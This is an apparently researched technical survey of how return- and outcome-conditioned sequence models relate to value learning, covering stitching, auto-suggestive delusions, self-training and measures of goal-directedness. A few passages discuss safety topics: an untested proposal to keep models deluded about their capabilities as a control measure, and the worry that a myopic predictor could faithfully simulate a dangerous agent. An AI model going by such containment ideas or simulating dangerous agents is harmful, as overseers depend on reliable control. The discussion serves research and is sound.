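A model that imitates players can outplay them if it samples at a low temperature. Sampling at temperature τ raises each predicted probability to the power 1/τ and rescales, so a low value favors the most probable action. Suppose every chess player in the data finds the best move 40% of the time and otherwise plays one of six bad moves, each 10% of the time. At temperature 1, the model also finds the best move 40% of the time. At temperature 0.5, it does so 0.16/(0.16 + 6 × 0.01), or about 73%, of the time,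 and near zero it almost always does. Low temperature works like a majority vote because the players choose the best move more often than any single bad move.

Zhang and colleagues tested this with transformers trained on human chess games from Lichess. They excluded games with players above a rating limit, and the training data contained only lists of moves, not the board or the rules. At a temperature near zero, models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached a rating of about 1500. A model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not exceed that limit.

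Lowering the temperature raised the first model's estimated chance of winning by only about 2 percentage points per position on average, but by more than 5 in some positions. That fits the idea that weak players often play reasonably and then blunder, each in a different way. The researchers suspect that a 1000-rated player resembles a 1500-rated player who makes random errors, but that the same isn't true of 1500- and 2000-rated players. In positions common enough to compare, moves did vary less in the datasets with higher limits, but with only three datasets, this evidence is only suggestive.

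The improvement came from low-temperature sampling, since these models were not conditioned on winning. It also depends on the demonstrators making different mistakes. If most of them make the same mistake, a low temperature leads the model to make it every time. Zhang and colleagues add that canceling errors is not evidence that a model can find solutions no human expert could.

*A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang et al., 2025) found the same effect with facts about a fictional world. Its 100 simulated experts each knew 20% of the facts and held random false beliefs about the rest. A small language model trained on the experts' writing answered more than 80% of questions correctly at temperature 0. At temperature 1, such models were about as accurate as a single expert.

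They also describe a second route, which works when experts mostly handle what they are good at. Suppose one operator shelves 90% of cups and 30% of bowls, and another does the reverse. On an even mix, each succeeds 60% of the time. If each operator made 80% of the recorded attempts at their own specialty, a plain clone succeeds in 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 78% of attempts. For two experts a and b, Abreu and colleagues prove that this route requires

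average of (a's reward − b's reward) × (a's share of the data − b's share) > 0,

where the average runs over situations. If each operator had handled half of the cups and half of the bowls, the average would be zero and the clone would succeed only 60% of the time.

Models can also be faster than their sources. Robots have folded laundry faster than their demonstrators, and transformers have learned in fewer steps than their source algorithms.

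### The best recorded trajectory

In a deterministic environment, a perfect return-conditioned model achieves any requested return that appears in the data from the same starting state. If the best tray had 4 mugs, a request for 4 produces 4 every time, which beats the best operator's average of 3.

Liu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *How to Provably Improve Return Conditioned Supervised Learning?*, trace the limit on these models' returns to two rules that keep targets within the data. The first target must be a recorded return, and the program must subtract each reward from the target as it arrives. An agent that follows both rules can only match returns that some recorded trajectory earned.

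The shortest-path demonstration by Chen and colleagues appears to break this limit, because a transformer trained on random walks found close to optimal paths. Several features of the setup made this easy. The data contained 1,000 ten-step walks on a graph of only 20 nodes, an average of about 500 moves per node, so many short routes had probably occurred by chance. Each walk that reached the goal also gave an example of how to get there from every node along the way. Each move had a predictable result, and the model predicted a new target at every node instead of subtracting from the first target, so it could switch from one recorded route to another.

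Chen and colleagues found that 15.8% of the generated paths did not appear in any recorded walk. A sequence model can therefore combine pieces of different trajectories, at least when the state is a single number and the data cover nearly everything. However, a new path isn't necessarily shorter than the best recorded one.

### Joining two trajectories

Researchers call this combining of pieces stitching. Suppose the old controllers started with some mugs on a tray and others on a cart, and earned a reward only when a mug reached the shelf:

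| Recorded route | Episodes | Return |
|---|---|---|
| Tray → side table | 50 | 0 |
| Tray → counter → sink | 50 | 0 |
| Cart → counter → shelf | 100 | 1 |

No mug in the records went from the tray to the shelf, but the arm can move one there by following the second route from the tray to the counter and then the third route from the counter to the shelf.

Returns for whole trajectories don't reveal this combination. The move from tray to counter has a return-to-go of 0 because the old controllers then put the mug in the sink. Dynamic programming evaluates single steps instead. A mug on the counter can reach the shelf, so the counter has a value of 1. Moving a mug there from the tray therefore also has a value of 1, even though the two steps come from different episodes.

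| Controller, starting from the tray | Mugs that reach the shelf |
|---|---|
| Return-conditioned, with a target of 0 throughout | 0% |
| Plain clone that sees only the current state | 33% |
| Return-conditioned, with a target of 0 at the tray and 1 at the counter | 50% |
| Dynamic programming | 100% |

The table omits a target of 1 at the tray because the data has no examples of it. The clone does surprisingly well because its input doesn't show where a mug on the counter came from, and two thirds of the mugs there went to the shelf. A Decision Transformer's input includes that history, and no mug from the tray ever earned a reward, so the model has no examples to follow even when the target is switched to 1 at the counter.

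The example above follows Brandfonbrener and colleagues, who also tested stitching with a simulated point that had to get around a wall. In the easier dataset, all paths from the start led to an area where other paths continued to the goal. A simple return-conditioned network did almost as well as value learning, but the Decision Transformer failed completely. The simple network also failed when the researchers added paths that left the start in a different direction. It had apparently been following the most common behavior, which in the easier dataset happened to lead toward the goal. One value-learning method that stays close to the recorded behavior also struggled on the harder dataset.

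*Closing the Gap between TD Learning and Supervised Learning* (Ghugare, Geist and colleagues, 2024) explains these failures as a lack of combinatorial generalization. The tray and the shelf each appear in the data, but never in the same trajectory, and the model has to handle them together. The paper distinguishes this ability from two others that people also call stitching: finding a good route that is rare in the data, and improving a policy over several rounds.

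More data from the same controllers doesn't help, because even a million further episodes would contain no mug that went from the tray to the shelf. The usual guarantees of supervised learning cover new examples from the training distribution, where the tray-to-shelf pair has zero probability. When Ghugare and colleagues built datasets that truly lacked such pairs, the Decision Transformer and the simple network both failed, even with abundant data. D4RL had partly hidden the problem because its data contained pairs that were supposedly unseen.

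### When good trajectories are exponentially rare

Sometimes the old controllers could have produced an excellent trajectory but almost never did. Brandfonbrener and colleagues constructed a deterministic example in which an episode lasts H steps and begins with a choice between two branches. On the better branch, one action earns 1 each time, but the old controllers chose it only 10% of the time. On the worse branch, one action earns 0.5 each time, and they chose it 50% of the time. After any other action on either branch, the controller earns nothing for the rest of the episode.

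To earn a return of k on the better branch, the controllers had to choose the rewarding action k times in a row, which had probability 0.1ᵏ. On the worse branch, they had to choose it 2k times in a row, which had probability 0.5²ᵏ = 0.25ᵏ. A return of 5 was therefore almost 100 times as likely on the worse branch, and a model conditioned on 5 nearly always takes that branch.

Only a target above H/2 favors the better branch, because the worse branch can't earn that much. But episodes that earn more than H/2 occur with probability at most 10^(−H/2), so the engineer needs on the order of 10^(H/2) episodes to see one, or ten billion for a 20-step task.

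Dynamic programming only needs examples of individual steps. The rewarding action on the better branch appears in about one episode in 20, so 100 episodes will almost certainly include it. Dynamic programming can then calculate that repeating the action is worth more than anything on the other branch.

A neural network might avoid this problem by learning from low-return examples how to earn a high return. To test this, Brandfonbrener and colleagues recorded a point moving mostly at random, with a reward of 1 inside a goal area and −1 in a ring around it. Most walks that reached the goal spent longer in the ring, so positive returns were very rare. The return-conditioned networks never learned to earn a positive return. They did well when the reward rose smoothly towards the goal, but IQL, a value-learning method, still did better.

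### What the repairs take from value learning

The most direct fix is to replace the recorded returns with Q-values. Liu and colleagues describe one such method, QDT by Yamagata and colleagues, which learns the optimal Q-function and then trains a Decision Transformer on returns relabeled with it. In the mug example, the label for moving a mug from the tray to the counter changes from 0 to 1. This method uses full dynamic programming, so it is also subject to any errors in the estimates. *Closing the Gap between TD Learning and Supervised Learning with Q-Conditioned Maximization* (2025) also adds a maximized Q-value to outcome-conditioned cloning.

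Liu and colleagues tried to avoid using a Q-function. At every step, their method conditions on the highest return-to-go that any recorded trajectory earned from the current state, which they call the in-distribution optimal return-to-go. For a mug on the tray, the targets are 0 and then 1. Both moves from the tray have a best recorded return of 0, so the first target doesn't favor the counter, and the arm succeeds 50% of the time.

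They therefore propose relabeling the data, working backwards through each trajectory:

new label = reward + max(best old label from the next state, new label of the next step).

After one pass, the label for moving a mug from the tray to the counter becomes 0 + 1 = 1, and the arm then succeeds every time. In a deterministic environment, H − 1 passes are enough to find the best policy that the data cover. Liu and colleagues distinguish this from dynamic programming because each pass uses labels that the previous pass established. Like dynamic programming, though, it in effect carries values back from later states to earlier ones.

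Even the simpler version has to estimate the highest recorded return. With its squared loss, Reinformer can predict a return that no episode earned, so Liu and colleagues also tried training it to predict a quantile, such as the 95th percentile. The right percentile depends on how rare good trajectories are. In a simulated maze where 10% of the trajectories led to the goal, the 95th percentile was high enough for stitching but the 85th wasn't. When only 1% led to the goal, the method succeeded with the 99th percentile and failed with the 90th.

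The benchmark results suggest how much the target alone contributes:

| Method | D4RL robots, mean of nine datasets | AntMaze, one medium maze |
|---|---|---|
| Decision Transformer | 74.7 | 0 |
| With the highest recorded return as the target | 76.4 | 3.4 |
| The same, with a Q-function in the policy's training | 85.0 | 48.4 |
| QT, which also uses a Q-function | 89.8 | 59.3 |

In the maze, where stitching matters most, nearly all the improvement came with the Q-function. These tests used the simpler version, without repeated relabeling.

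Another fix, from Ghugare and colleagues, is to create new training goals. They look for places where two trajectories pass close together, then give a step from one trajectory a goal from the later part of the other. Moving a mug from the tray to the counter thus becomes an example of how to get it to the shelf. Across ten environments, this improved supervised methods' performance by up to a factor of 2.5. The method needs no value function, but it needs a good measure of distance between states and joins only two trajectories at a time.

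Lawson, Sreenivas and colleagues (2026), in *Imagining Goals with Geometric Horizon Models for Policy Generalization*, use a generative model to imagine goals that may lie several trajectories away. A geometric horizon model takes a state and an action and generates a state that the agent might reach later. It satisfies

M(future | s, a) = (1 − γ) × P(next state | s, a) + γ × average of M(future | s′, a′),

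where s′ and a′ are the next state and action, and γ sets how far ahead the model looks. With γ = 0.998, it looks ahead about 500 steps on average.

The model uses its own predictions at the next state as training targets, as in Q-learning. Its predictions for the counter also draw on the cart episodes, so it can generate the shelf as a possible future for a mug on the tray. The policy then trains by goal-conditioned cloning, with recorded goals for half the examples and imagined goals for the rest.

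| Tasks that require stitching | Cloning alone | With imagined goals |
|---|---|---|
| Point mazes | 31% | 79% |
| Mazes for a four-legged robot, from images | 29% | 56% |
| Moving cubes and solving button puzzles | 13% | 52% |

In the largest point maze, success rose from 0% to 54%, although the training trajectories covered at most four cells of a maze. When Lawson and colleagues trained the generator only on futures from the same trajectory, average success in the point mazes was just 37%. This is good evidence that the improvement comes from passing predictions back between trajectories, not simply from extra data. Value learning still did better on some tasks, such as the image-based mazes, where a value-learning method called HIQL averaged 69%.

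Lawson and colleagues also proved that training only on perfectly imagined goals is equivalent to weighting each cloned action by its Q-value under the combined behavior of all the old controllers. This amounts to one round of policy improvement, so it may not find the best policy the data allow.

### New trials

None of these repairs can show what happens after an action that nobody tried. New trials can, and they remove the ceiling by adding new data. If an arm shelves 5 mugs once, perhaps by accident, the data then includes a trajectory better than any the operators recorded, and the model can learn to imitate it in the next round of training. In theory, repeating exact conditioning in this way leads to the best policy that uses only actions the original policy sometimes took.

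*Self-Improving Embodied Foundation Models* (2025) describes a robot that learned a skill missing from its demonstrations, which showed only how to push blocks around a table. The robot practiced pushing an artificial banana to various places instead. After about eight hours of practice on two robot stations, the success rate had risen from about 63% to 85%. The policy, the reward function and the success detector all came from the same pretrained model, which supplied knowledge that the demonstrations lacked. Because the robot already succeeded more often than not, its practice produced plenty of successes to learn from. A robot that started near 0% would probably have needed relabeled goals or some other help with exploration first.

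## Why a perfect predictor can still act badly

New trials also correct two faults that no amount of recorded behavior can fix. Both arise because the model learns from actions other agents chose but must then choose its own.

Another agent's action is evidence about what that agent knows and how skilled it is. If an experienced trader buys a stock, a bystander can reasonably infer that the price is about to rise, but if the bystander buys the stock after tossing a coin, the purchase is no evidence about the price. A sequence model's input uses the same "buy" token for both purchases, so it doesn't distinguish them.

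### The trader's missing knowledge

Douglas and colleagues describe a trader who always knows whether a stock is about to rise or fall, and so always makes a profit. The records contain the trades and profits but not the knowledge behind them.

If rises and falls are equally common, a perfect predictor gives buying and selling a probability of 50% each. It also correctly predicts that the trader will profit either way. But when the model trades, it buys or sells at random and profits only half the time. It still predicts a profit with certainty, because every purchase in the data came just before a rise and every sale just before a fall.

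Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021), in *Shaking the foundations*, analyze this error, known as an auto-suggestive delusion. Bayes' rule gives

P(rise | buy) = P(buy | rise) × P(rise) / P(buy) = 1 × 0.5 / 0.5 = 1.

That is right for the trader's purchases. Nothing connects the model's own purchases to the price, so they call for a different calculation. In the notation of causal inference, do(buy) means that someone set the action without using the hidden information:

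P(rise | do(buy)) = P(rise) = 0.5.

An action treated this way is called an intervention. What happens afterwards is still an ordinary observation, so if the model buys and loses money, it can infer that the price fell.

Language models may make the same mistake. In an example from Douglas and colleagues, a model that doesn't know who wrote a research paper guesses "Maxwell". That guess then becomes part of the model's input. The model treats it as evidence that Maxwell is the author, because the people who wrote its training text often knew such things, and it repeats the claim with more confidence.

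### When failure increases confidence

In longer tasks, a delusion can outweigh the feedback that should correct it. Ortega and colleagues modeled an expert at a bandit task with five arms. The best arm pays out 75% of the time, and each of the others pays out 25% of the time. The expert knows which arm is best and pulls it 60% of the time and each of the others 10%.

Suppose an imitator that doesn't know the best arm pulls arm 1 three times and gets no reward. The table shows the probability it should assign to arm 1 being the best, depending on whether it counts its own pulls as the expert's.

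| Unrewarded pulls of arm 1 | Own pulls counted as evidence | Own pulls treated as interventions |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% |
| 1 | 33% | 8% |
| 2 | 50% | 3% |
| 3 | 67% | 1% |

In the middle column, each unrewarded pull of arm 1 doubles the odds that arm 1 is the best arm. An expert is six times as likely to pull an arm if it is the best one, and a pull is only a third as likely to fail on the best arm as on another, so each failed pull multiplies the odds by 6 × 1/3 = 2.

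Ortega and colleagues ran each version three times, for 20 pulls per run. When the imitator counted its own pulls as evidence, two of the three runs settled on a wrong arm. When it treated them as interventions, all three ended up mostly pulling the best arm. The second version is Thompson sampling, which the Decision-Pretrained Transformer learned from data collected without knowledge of the best arm.

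In *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts* (2022), Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues studied a similar task over 2,000 steps. In some settings, the imitator chose its first arm at random and then kept repeating it, so it was right only a fifth of the time. Small changes in the feedback noise or the expert's error rate could determine whether an imitator matched the expert or failed. Imitation worked in a wider range of settings when the expert made more mistakes, because each of the expert's actions was then weaker evidence of which arm was right.

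Engineers had already seen imitation-trained driving systems repeat their last steering or braking command. In simulated control tasks with hidden information, Swamy and colleagues found that cloned controllers did worse when they could see their own history. This problem rarely appears in standard robot benchmarks because the learner sees everything the expert saw. If the observations fully describe the situation, conditioning on an action gives the same prediction as intervening to choose it.

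A requested return can similarly mislead a model. Ortega and colleagues point out that choosing a goal is also an action, and that conditioning on that goal gives the model false evidence about hidden circumstances, much as requesting a return that depends on luck does.

### How to train on interventions

A network trained only to predict recorded actions has no separate way to process actions of its own. Ortega and colleagues propose a training method, called counterfactual teaching, that requires a live expert:

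1. The program draws a hidden situation, such as which arm is best, and reveals it only to the expert.
2. The model predicts the expert's next action, then samples an action from that prediction and carries it out.
3. The expert reveals what they would have done at that point. The loss depends on the probability that the model gave to the expert's action, not on the action it took.
4. The model's action and its real result enter the history, and the process returns to step 2.

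The actions in this history carry no hidden knowledge, so the network learns to use only their results as evidence about the situation.

Recorded demonstrations can't replace the expert. If the model buys where the recorded trader sold, the recording doesn't show what happens next. Switching to a recording that begins with a purchase doesn't solve this, because it may come from a day when the price was rising. Even if the dataset contained every possible sequence, the recordings would still depend on the hidden situation. Ortega and colleagues left imitation from demonstrations alone as an open problem. Solving it requires some assumptions about what the expert knew.

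Douglas and colleagues show that retraining on the model's own attempts also removes the delusion, if the results are real and the hidden situation is drawn independently of the action. In the model's own trading records, half of the purchases lose money. A model retrained on these records correctly predicts a 50% chance of profit. It still has no information about where the price is going, so it earns no more than before.

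### The padlock experiment

One test of this used a simulated padlock with 15 switches. The first ten positions of the code are always the same, and the last five are random. The experts in the training data know the whole code and set it correctly, one switch at a time.

A model trained on this data becomes overconfident, as a version with three switches in unknown settings shows. Flipping each switch once, in turn, tries four of the eight combinations, counting the starting one. If the first three fail, the fourth has a one in five chance of opening the padlock. But the model predicts success with near certainty, because the experts in the training data flip only the switches that need flipping.

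Douglas and colleagues retrained a small transformer on its own attempts, with the failures labeled as failures. This reduced the delusion measure, which is the KL divergence between the model's predictions of success and the correct probabilities, from 1.39 to 0.18. A model that predicted certain success when the true chance was one in four would score 1.39.

The predictions became much more accurate, but the success rate rose only from 16.3% to 17.1%. The model still had to guess the random switches. The demonstrations did help, since a model trained only on random play opened 0.05% of padlocks.

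### An opening that depends on later moves

The other failure comes from missing information about who will make the later moves. Douglas and colleagues call it predictor-policy incoherence and illustrate it with a game in which a player chooses a diamond or a heart in each of three rounds. Choosing three diamonds always wins, opening with a heart wins half the time whatever follows, and opening with a diamond but later choosing a heart always loses.

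Suppose 800 people play at random:

| First card | Players | Winners | Share of winners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond | 400 | 100 | 1/3 |
| Heart | 400 | 200 | 2/3 |

Only a quarter of players who open with a diamond go on to choose two more. A model conditioned on winning therefore opens with a diamond only a third of the time, although that is the best opening. When it opens with a diamond, it always chooses two more, because every winner who opened that way did.

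The model's success rate is 1/3 × 1 + 2/3 × 1/2 = 2/3. That is much better than the random players' 3/8, but a player who always chose diamonds would win every time. Taking the most probable action at each step lowers the model's success rate to 1/2, because it then always opens with a heart.

The model chooses its opening as if a random player would finish the game. The same weakness made the handle grip look bad when the old controllers carried the mug too fast. Fitting the random players' games perfectly doesn't remove it, because those players did do worse after opening with a diamond.

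*Goal-Direction for Simulated Agents*, an earlier forum essay on the same ideas, suggests dividing each action's conditioned probability by its ordinary probability, the same ratio that Eysenbach and colleagues used to correct relabeled imitation. In the essay's example, all 5 careful investors and 45 of 995 lottery players get rich, so a predictor conditioned on success gives lottery tickets a higher probability than careful investment. Dividing by the ordinary probabilities ranks careful investment far above lottery tickets.

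The division doesn't help in the card game, where both openings are equally popular. Hearts still score twice as high as diamonds, because the success rates come from random players.

Repeated practice helps. After the first round of conditioning, the model wins every game it opens with a diamond. A second round raises the probability of that opening from 33% to 50%, and a third to 67%. The convergence theorem described earlier guarantees that the model eventually always plays diamonds.

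### The tic-tac-toe experiment

Douglas and colleagues trained a Decision Transformer with 2.7 million parameters on all 255,168 possible games of tic-tac-toe. They conditioned it on victory, recorded 10,000 of its games against a random opponent, trained it further on those games, and repeated the process. A win scores 1 and a draw 0.5. The last column shows incoherence, measured by how far the model's victory-conditioned policy differs from its unconditioned policy.

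| Victory-conditioned model | Score moving first | Score moving second | Incoherence moving first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before practice | 0.71 | 0.62 | 4.48 |
| After one round | 0.82 | 0.68 | 4.05 |
| After two rounds | 0.83 | 0.68 | 4.63 |

The model practiced only as first player, but it also improved as second player. When it moved first without the victory condition, its score rose from 0.57 to 0.77, so practice also changed its ordinary predictions.

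The incoherence measure fell and then rose above its starting value. The theorem guarantees zero incoherence only after unlimited practice, so this rise doesn't contradict it. But it remains unclear whether reduced incoherence caused the better play. Extra training may account for some of the gain, since the experiment had no comparison model trained for longer on the original games.

Both experiments used tiny models and games with a few simple rules. They show that the failures can occur and that practice helps, but not how much either failure limits a large model.

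### Tests in language models

Language models are harder to test because their training text comes from countless writers whose knowledge and skill nobody recorded. The closest match to the trader is a model trained on solutions that it wrote with the answer in view. In *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026) had a 7-billion-parameter model write two sets of 800 correct solutions to math problems, one with a reference solution in view and one without. The solutions written with the reference were about a sixth as long and contained far fewer words such as "wait" and "maybe".

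Kim and colleagues then trained the model on each set. Its score on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, fell from 54.8% to 20.2% with the first set but only to 51.0% with the second. Every training solution was correct, but those in the first set relied on information that the model wouldn't have in the test. The model had learned to write confidently without the knowledge that justified it. Some of the loss may come from shorter reasoning.

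*Overcoming Scaling Limits in On-Policy Self-Distillation for LLM Reasoning* (2026) gives a formal reason for this limit. A student without access to its teacher's reference can at best match the teacher's predictions averaged over the possible references. For the trader, that average means buying half the time. A stronger teacher doesn't necessarily solve this. In *Privileged Teachers Were Never About Teaching Knowledge* (2026), a 4-billion-parameter teacher helped a smaller student less when the teacher was given the solutions.

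Other experiments test whether a model treats its own past output as evidence of how to continue. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) had models keep a running total over many turns and replaced some of their earlier answers with wrong ones. The more errors the history contained, the less accurate the models were at turn 100. This was true even of models with more than 200 billion parameters. If the aim is to predict the text, a history full of errors is good evidence that the next answer will also be wrong.

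Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering did not show this effect, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning had trained these models to succeed rather than to produce likely continuations. Another possible reason is that their earlier reasoning was no longer in their input and they didn't refer back to their old answers. Similarly, *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (2025) reports that errors inserted into a model's reasoning substantially hurt the performance of every model tested except R1, which was trained with reinforcement learning.

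Reasoning models can still be misled by mistakes in their context. In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave 11 of these models incorrect draft solutions and told them to check the drafts before solving the problem. On ten hard AIME problems, one wrong draft lowered GPT-OSS-20B's accuracy from 52% to 18%, but GPT-5's only from 89% to 88%. Telling models that the draft was wrong generally didn't restore their accuracy. The drafts came from other models, so this is only a partial test of how a model treats its own actions. But GPT-OSS-20B's accuracy also gradually declined when it repeatedly revised its own answers.

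Small models also repeat actions somewhat like the predictor in the bandit example. In *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) gave Gemma 2 models bandit histories in which one action appeared many times. The 2-billion-parameter model chose the most frequent action 96% of the time, even if its reward was low, while the 27-billion-parameter model did so 14% of the time. Schmied and colleagues attribute the repetition to supervised pretraining. Reinforcement learning on the models' own reasoning and rewards made them explore more, though still not optimally.

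These results fit the theory, but most could have other explanations, such as a general tendency to copy from the input. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026), for example, inserting a single sentence that named another move as correct usually changed the agent's preferred move. This happened 62.5% of the time even when the agent had been at least 95% sure of its original choice. An agent that treated the sentence as honest evidence might also switch moves.

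### From predictor to agent

When a model trains on its own attempts, it learns to predict the effects of its own choices, an ability an agent needs to choose well. Each action in the new data depends only on information the model had, so the action is no longer evidence of something the model couldn't see. The model also makes the moves that follow, so an opening's success rate reflects how well the model can finish.

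Douglas and colleagues suggest that this is one reason fine-tuning on a model's own outputs, as in reinforcement learning from human feedback, makes language models more capable. But Ortega and colleagues warn that simply adding a model's text to the next training dataset confirms the model's delusions. The padlock model improved because its failures were labeled as failures.

Both faults limit what an agent can do, so Douglas and colleagues propose that developers might sometimes leave them in place as a safety measure. A developer could design the training data so that a powerful model misjudges what it can control, or which long sequences of actions it can complete. The model would then avoid certain plans, including dangerous ones that require many good moves in a row.

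Douglas and colleagues did not test the proposal, and their results suggest that the protection would be fragile. A short period of practice removed most of the padlock model's delusion, and developers routinely give language models this kind of practice to make them more useful. A mistaken agent also does not always act cautiously. The deluded trader expects a profit from every trade, and the card player usually passes up a certain win for a coin toss.

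## Do outcome-conditioned predictors have goals?

Training a predictor on its own attempts makes it more like an agent, but people disagree about whether such a system has goals. With the same weights, the mug controller from the two-grip example uses the handle grip 60% of the time when conditioned on success and 10% when conditioned on failure. If anything is trying to shelve mugs, it could be the network, the network together with its condition, or the whole process that produced them.

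### A goal supplied in the input

Some AI safety researchers call the network a simulator because it has learned how recorded behavior continues and predicts skilled and clumsy operators alike. In their view, an agent appears only when somebody supplies a starting point, such as a target return, and the goal belongs to that simulated agent, not the network. The philosopher David Chalmers similarly compared the language model GPT-3 to a chameleon that can take the shape of many agents.

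Douglas and colleagues describe a related argument by Shanahan and others (2023) that a language model simulates a weighted combination of all the agents that fit the text so far. A return-conditioned model does the same with operators. Suppose two operators each produced half of the trays that earned 4. One starts with the leftmost mug 90% of the time and the other 20%. A model conditioned on a return of 4 starts with that mug 55% of the time. If it starts with a different mug, the second operator's weight rises from 50% to 89%, and the rest of the tray will mostly resemble that operator's work.

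The main argument for the simulator view comes from the training objective. The loss compares each predicted action with a recorded one and doesn't measure the consequences of the model's own action. Training therefore doesn't favor networks that act to make later predictions easier or to protect the target they were given. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) calls a predictor myopic if it makes each prediction as good as possible without regard to later ones. Such a predictor would not turn the world into a supercomputer for making predictions, unless it was predicting an agent that would. This exception matters because a faithful simulation of a dangerous agent takes the same actions as the agent.

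### Whether assuming a goal helps to predict behavior

The philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed a test that ignores how a system works inside. On his view, the intentional stance, we may attribute goals to a system if doing so helps us predict what it will do. In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) turned this idea into a number, called maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG). The calculation has four steps:

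1. Choose a candidate goal, written as a utility function.
2. For each level of success that the system could reach, find the most random policy that reaches it. This assumes nothing about the system beyond the goal and its competence.
3. Pick the policy from step 2 that best predicts the system's actual choices.
4. Measure how much better its predictions are than uniform guesses.

For a single decision with n possible actions, this gives

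MEG = max over β of the average of [log π_β(a|s) − log(1/n)], where π_β(a|s) ∝ exp(β × Q(s,a)).

Here Q is the expected utility of an action and β stands for competence. At β = 0 the policy is random, and at large β it nearly always picks the best action. If a mouse can walk in two directions and always walks towards a piece of cheese, it scores log 2, or 0.69. If it does so 80% of the time, it scores 0.19.

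The table applies the measure to the mug task, with a mug on the shelf as the candidate goal.

| Controller | Uses the handle grip | MEG | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old controllers | 20% | 0.19 | Away from success |
| Conditioned on failure | 10% | 0.37 | Away from success |
| Conditioned on success | 60% | 0.02 | Towards success |
| After three rounds of conditioning on success | 98% | 0.60 | Towards success |
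| Always the handle | 100% | 0.69 | Towards success |

The basic measure does not distinguish reliable success from reliable failure, since both are equally unlikely to happen by accident. MacDermott and colleagues suggest adding a minus sign to the score of any policy that does worse than random choice. Conditioning on success doubled the old controllers' success rate, but the resulting policy scores almost zero because the measure compares it with uniform guessing, and a 60–40 split is close to a coin toss.

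They recommend letting the utility depend on the instruction too when a system takes instructions. Suppose the engineer requests success half the time and failure the other half. If utility depends only on where the mug ends up, the controller scores 0.05, and the best-fitting goal is failure. If utility can also depend on the request, it scores 0.19. Assuming that the controller does what the engineer requests therefore predicts its behavior better than assuming any fixed preference about where the mug ends up, which fits the simulator view fairly well.

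MacDermott and colleagues also tested MEG in a small gridworld with a cliff and gusts of wind. The score fell towards zero as they mixed more random actions into a good policy. It also fell, from 37.8 to 21.4, when they made the task easier by adding a second goal square, because more policies do well on an easy task. When they instead searched for the best-fitting goal, the score hardly changed between the two tasks (34.3 and 32.1). The agent always headed for the nearest goal square, so a narrower goal still predicted its path well.

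The score depends heavily on which variables the utility may include. If these include the system's own actions, every deterministic policy gets the maximum score, so scoring a language model against its own text would reveal little. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that no such measure can be objective, partly because any goal has endless versions, such as winning a tennis match and winning it within a certain time. A Decision Transformer with a target of 3 might be aiming to shelve exactly three mugs, to shelve at least three, or to work like an operator who shelved three. These descriptions can fit every recorded tray equally well but predict different behavior on a new one.

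Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that a score describes how well a formal model fits a system. MacDermott and colleagues partly agree, since they treat MEG as evidence and warn that a low score doesn't rule out a goal. Everitt and others have proposed a different method, which estimates what a system is able to do and then measures how fully it uses those abilities. An arm would then not be judged to lack a goal just because it was clumsy.

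### Whether the system would adapt

A system can also serve a goal by accident. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe, but would be the same size if the pipe were wider. The paper defines an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects.

In their main example, a mouse on ice can go left or right. It ends up on its chosen side with probability 75%, and otherwise slips to the other side. The cheese is on the right 90% of the time, so going right gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 70%. If the experimenters now put the cheese on the left 90% of the time, going left becomes the better choice. Even an ideal agent can't respond to a change it can't detect, but a mouse that learns of the change, perhaps over many trials, will switch.

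Further experiments distinguish an agent's goal from its means of reaching it. A mouse that cares only about cheese adjusts to how slippery the ice is, but it stops adjusting if its position no longer affects whether it gets the cheese.

By this definition, an existing thermostat is not an agent, because it would behave the same way if somebody rewired the heater to cool the room. Its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the rewiring, so the thermostat together with its design process is an agent. Kenton and colleagues apply the same reasoning to reinforcement learning. The trained policy is generally not an agent, because its weights no longer change, but the training process is.

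### One mug controller, three changes

Suppose an engineer changes the mug controller's condition from "success" to "failure" and then back. Next, the mugs arrive with greasy handles, which swaps the two grips' success rates. Finally, the engineer records new attempts and retrains the model, again conditioning on success.

| Change | Controller's behavior | MEG, with success as the goal | Causal test |
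|---|---|---|---|
| Condition becomes "failure" | Handle grip falls from 60% to 10% | Goes from 0.02 towards success to 0.37 away from it | Doesn't apply, since each grip still has the same results |
| Grips trade success rates | Handle grip stays at 60%; success falls from 40% to 30% | 0.02, but now away from success | The frozen network is not an agent |
| One round of retraining | Handle grip falls to 20%; success rises to 50% | 0.19 towards success | The training loop is an agent |

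On the simulator view, the network is always a predictor, and only the request or the records change. The intentional stance and the causal test differ most clearly over the frozen network. Before the handles became greasy, an observer could predict the controller slightly better by assuming it was trying to shelve mugs. The greasy handles show that this assumption worked partly by an accident of the environment. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that their score covers only the situations in which it is measured, and suggest that changing the environment could help separate true goals from spurious ones.

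They also criticize Kenton and colleagues' causal test, which in their view can find an agent in one drawing of the mouse example and none in another, depending on which variables the modeler labels as mechanisms. It also gives a yes-or-no answer where a graded one might be better. The causal test is more useful for the mug controller, however, because it correctly implies that the frozen arm will keep reaching for greasy handles and that regular retraining on its successes will correct this.

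Retraining would let the new consequences affect the weights only if the engineer selected or labeled the successes. If the engineer cloned all the new attempts regardless of outcome, the model would learn to use the handle 60% of the time again.

A network can sometimes adapt even when its weights are fixed. A transformer trained on learning histories changes its behavior as results accumulate in its input. It can pass the causal test without retraining, at least for the kinds of change its training covered. A Decision Transformer might too, if its data contained both kinds of mugs and its input showed which grips had recently failed.

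### Inside a small Decision Transformer

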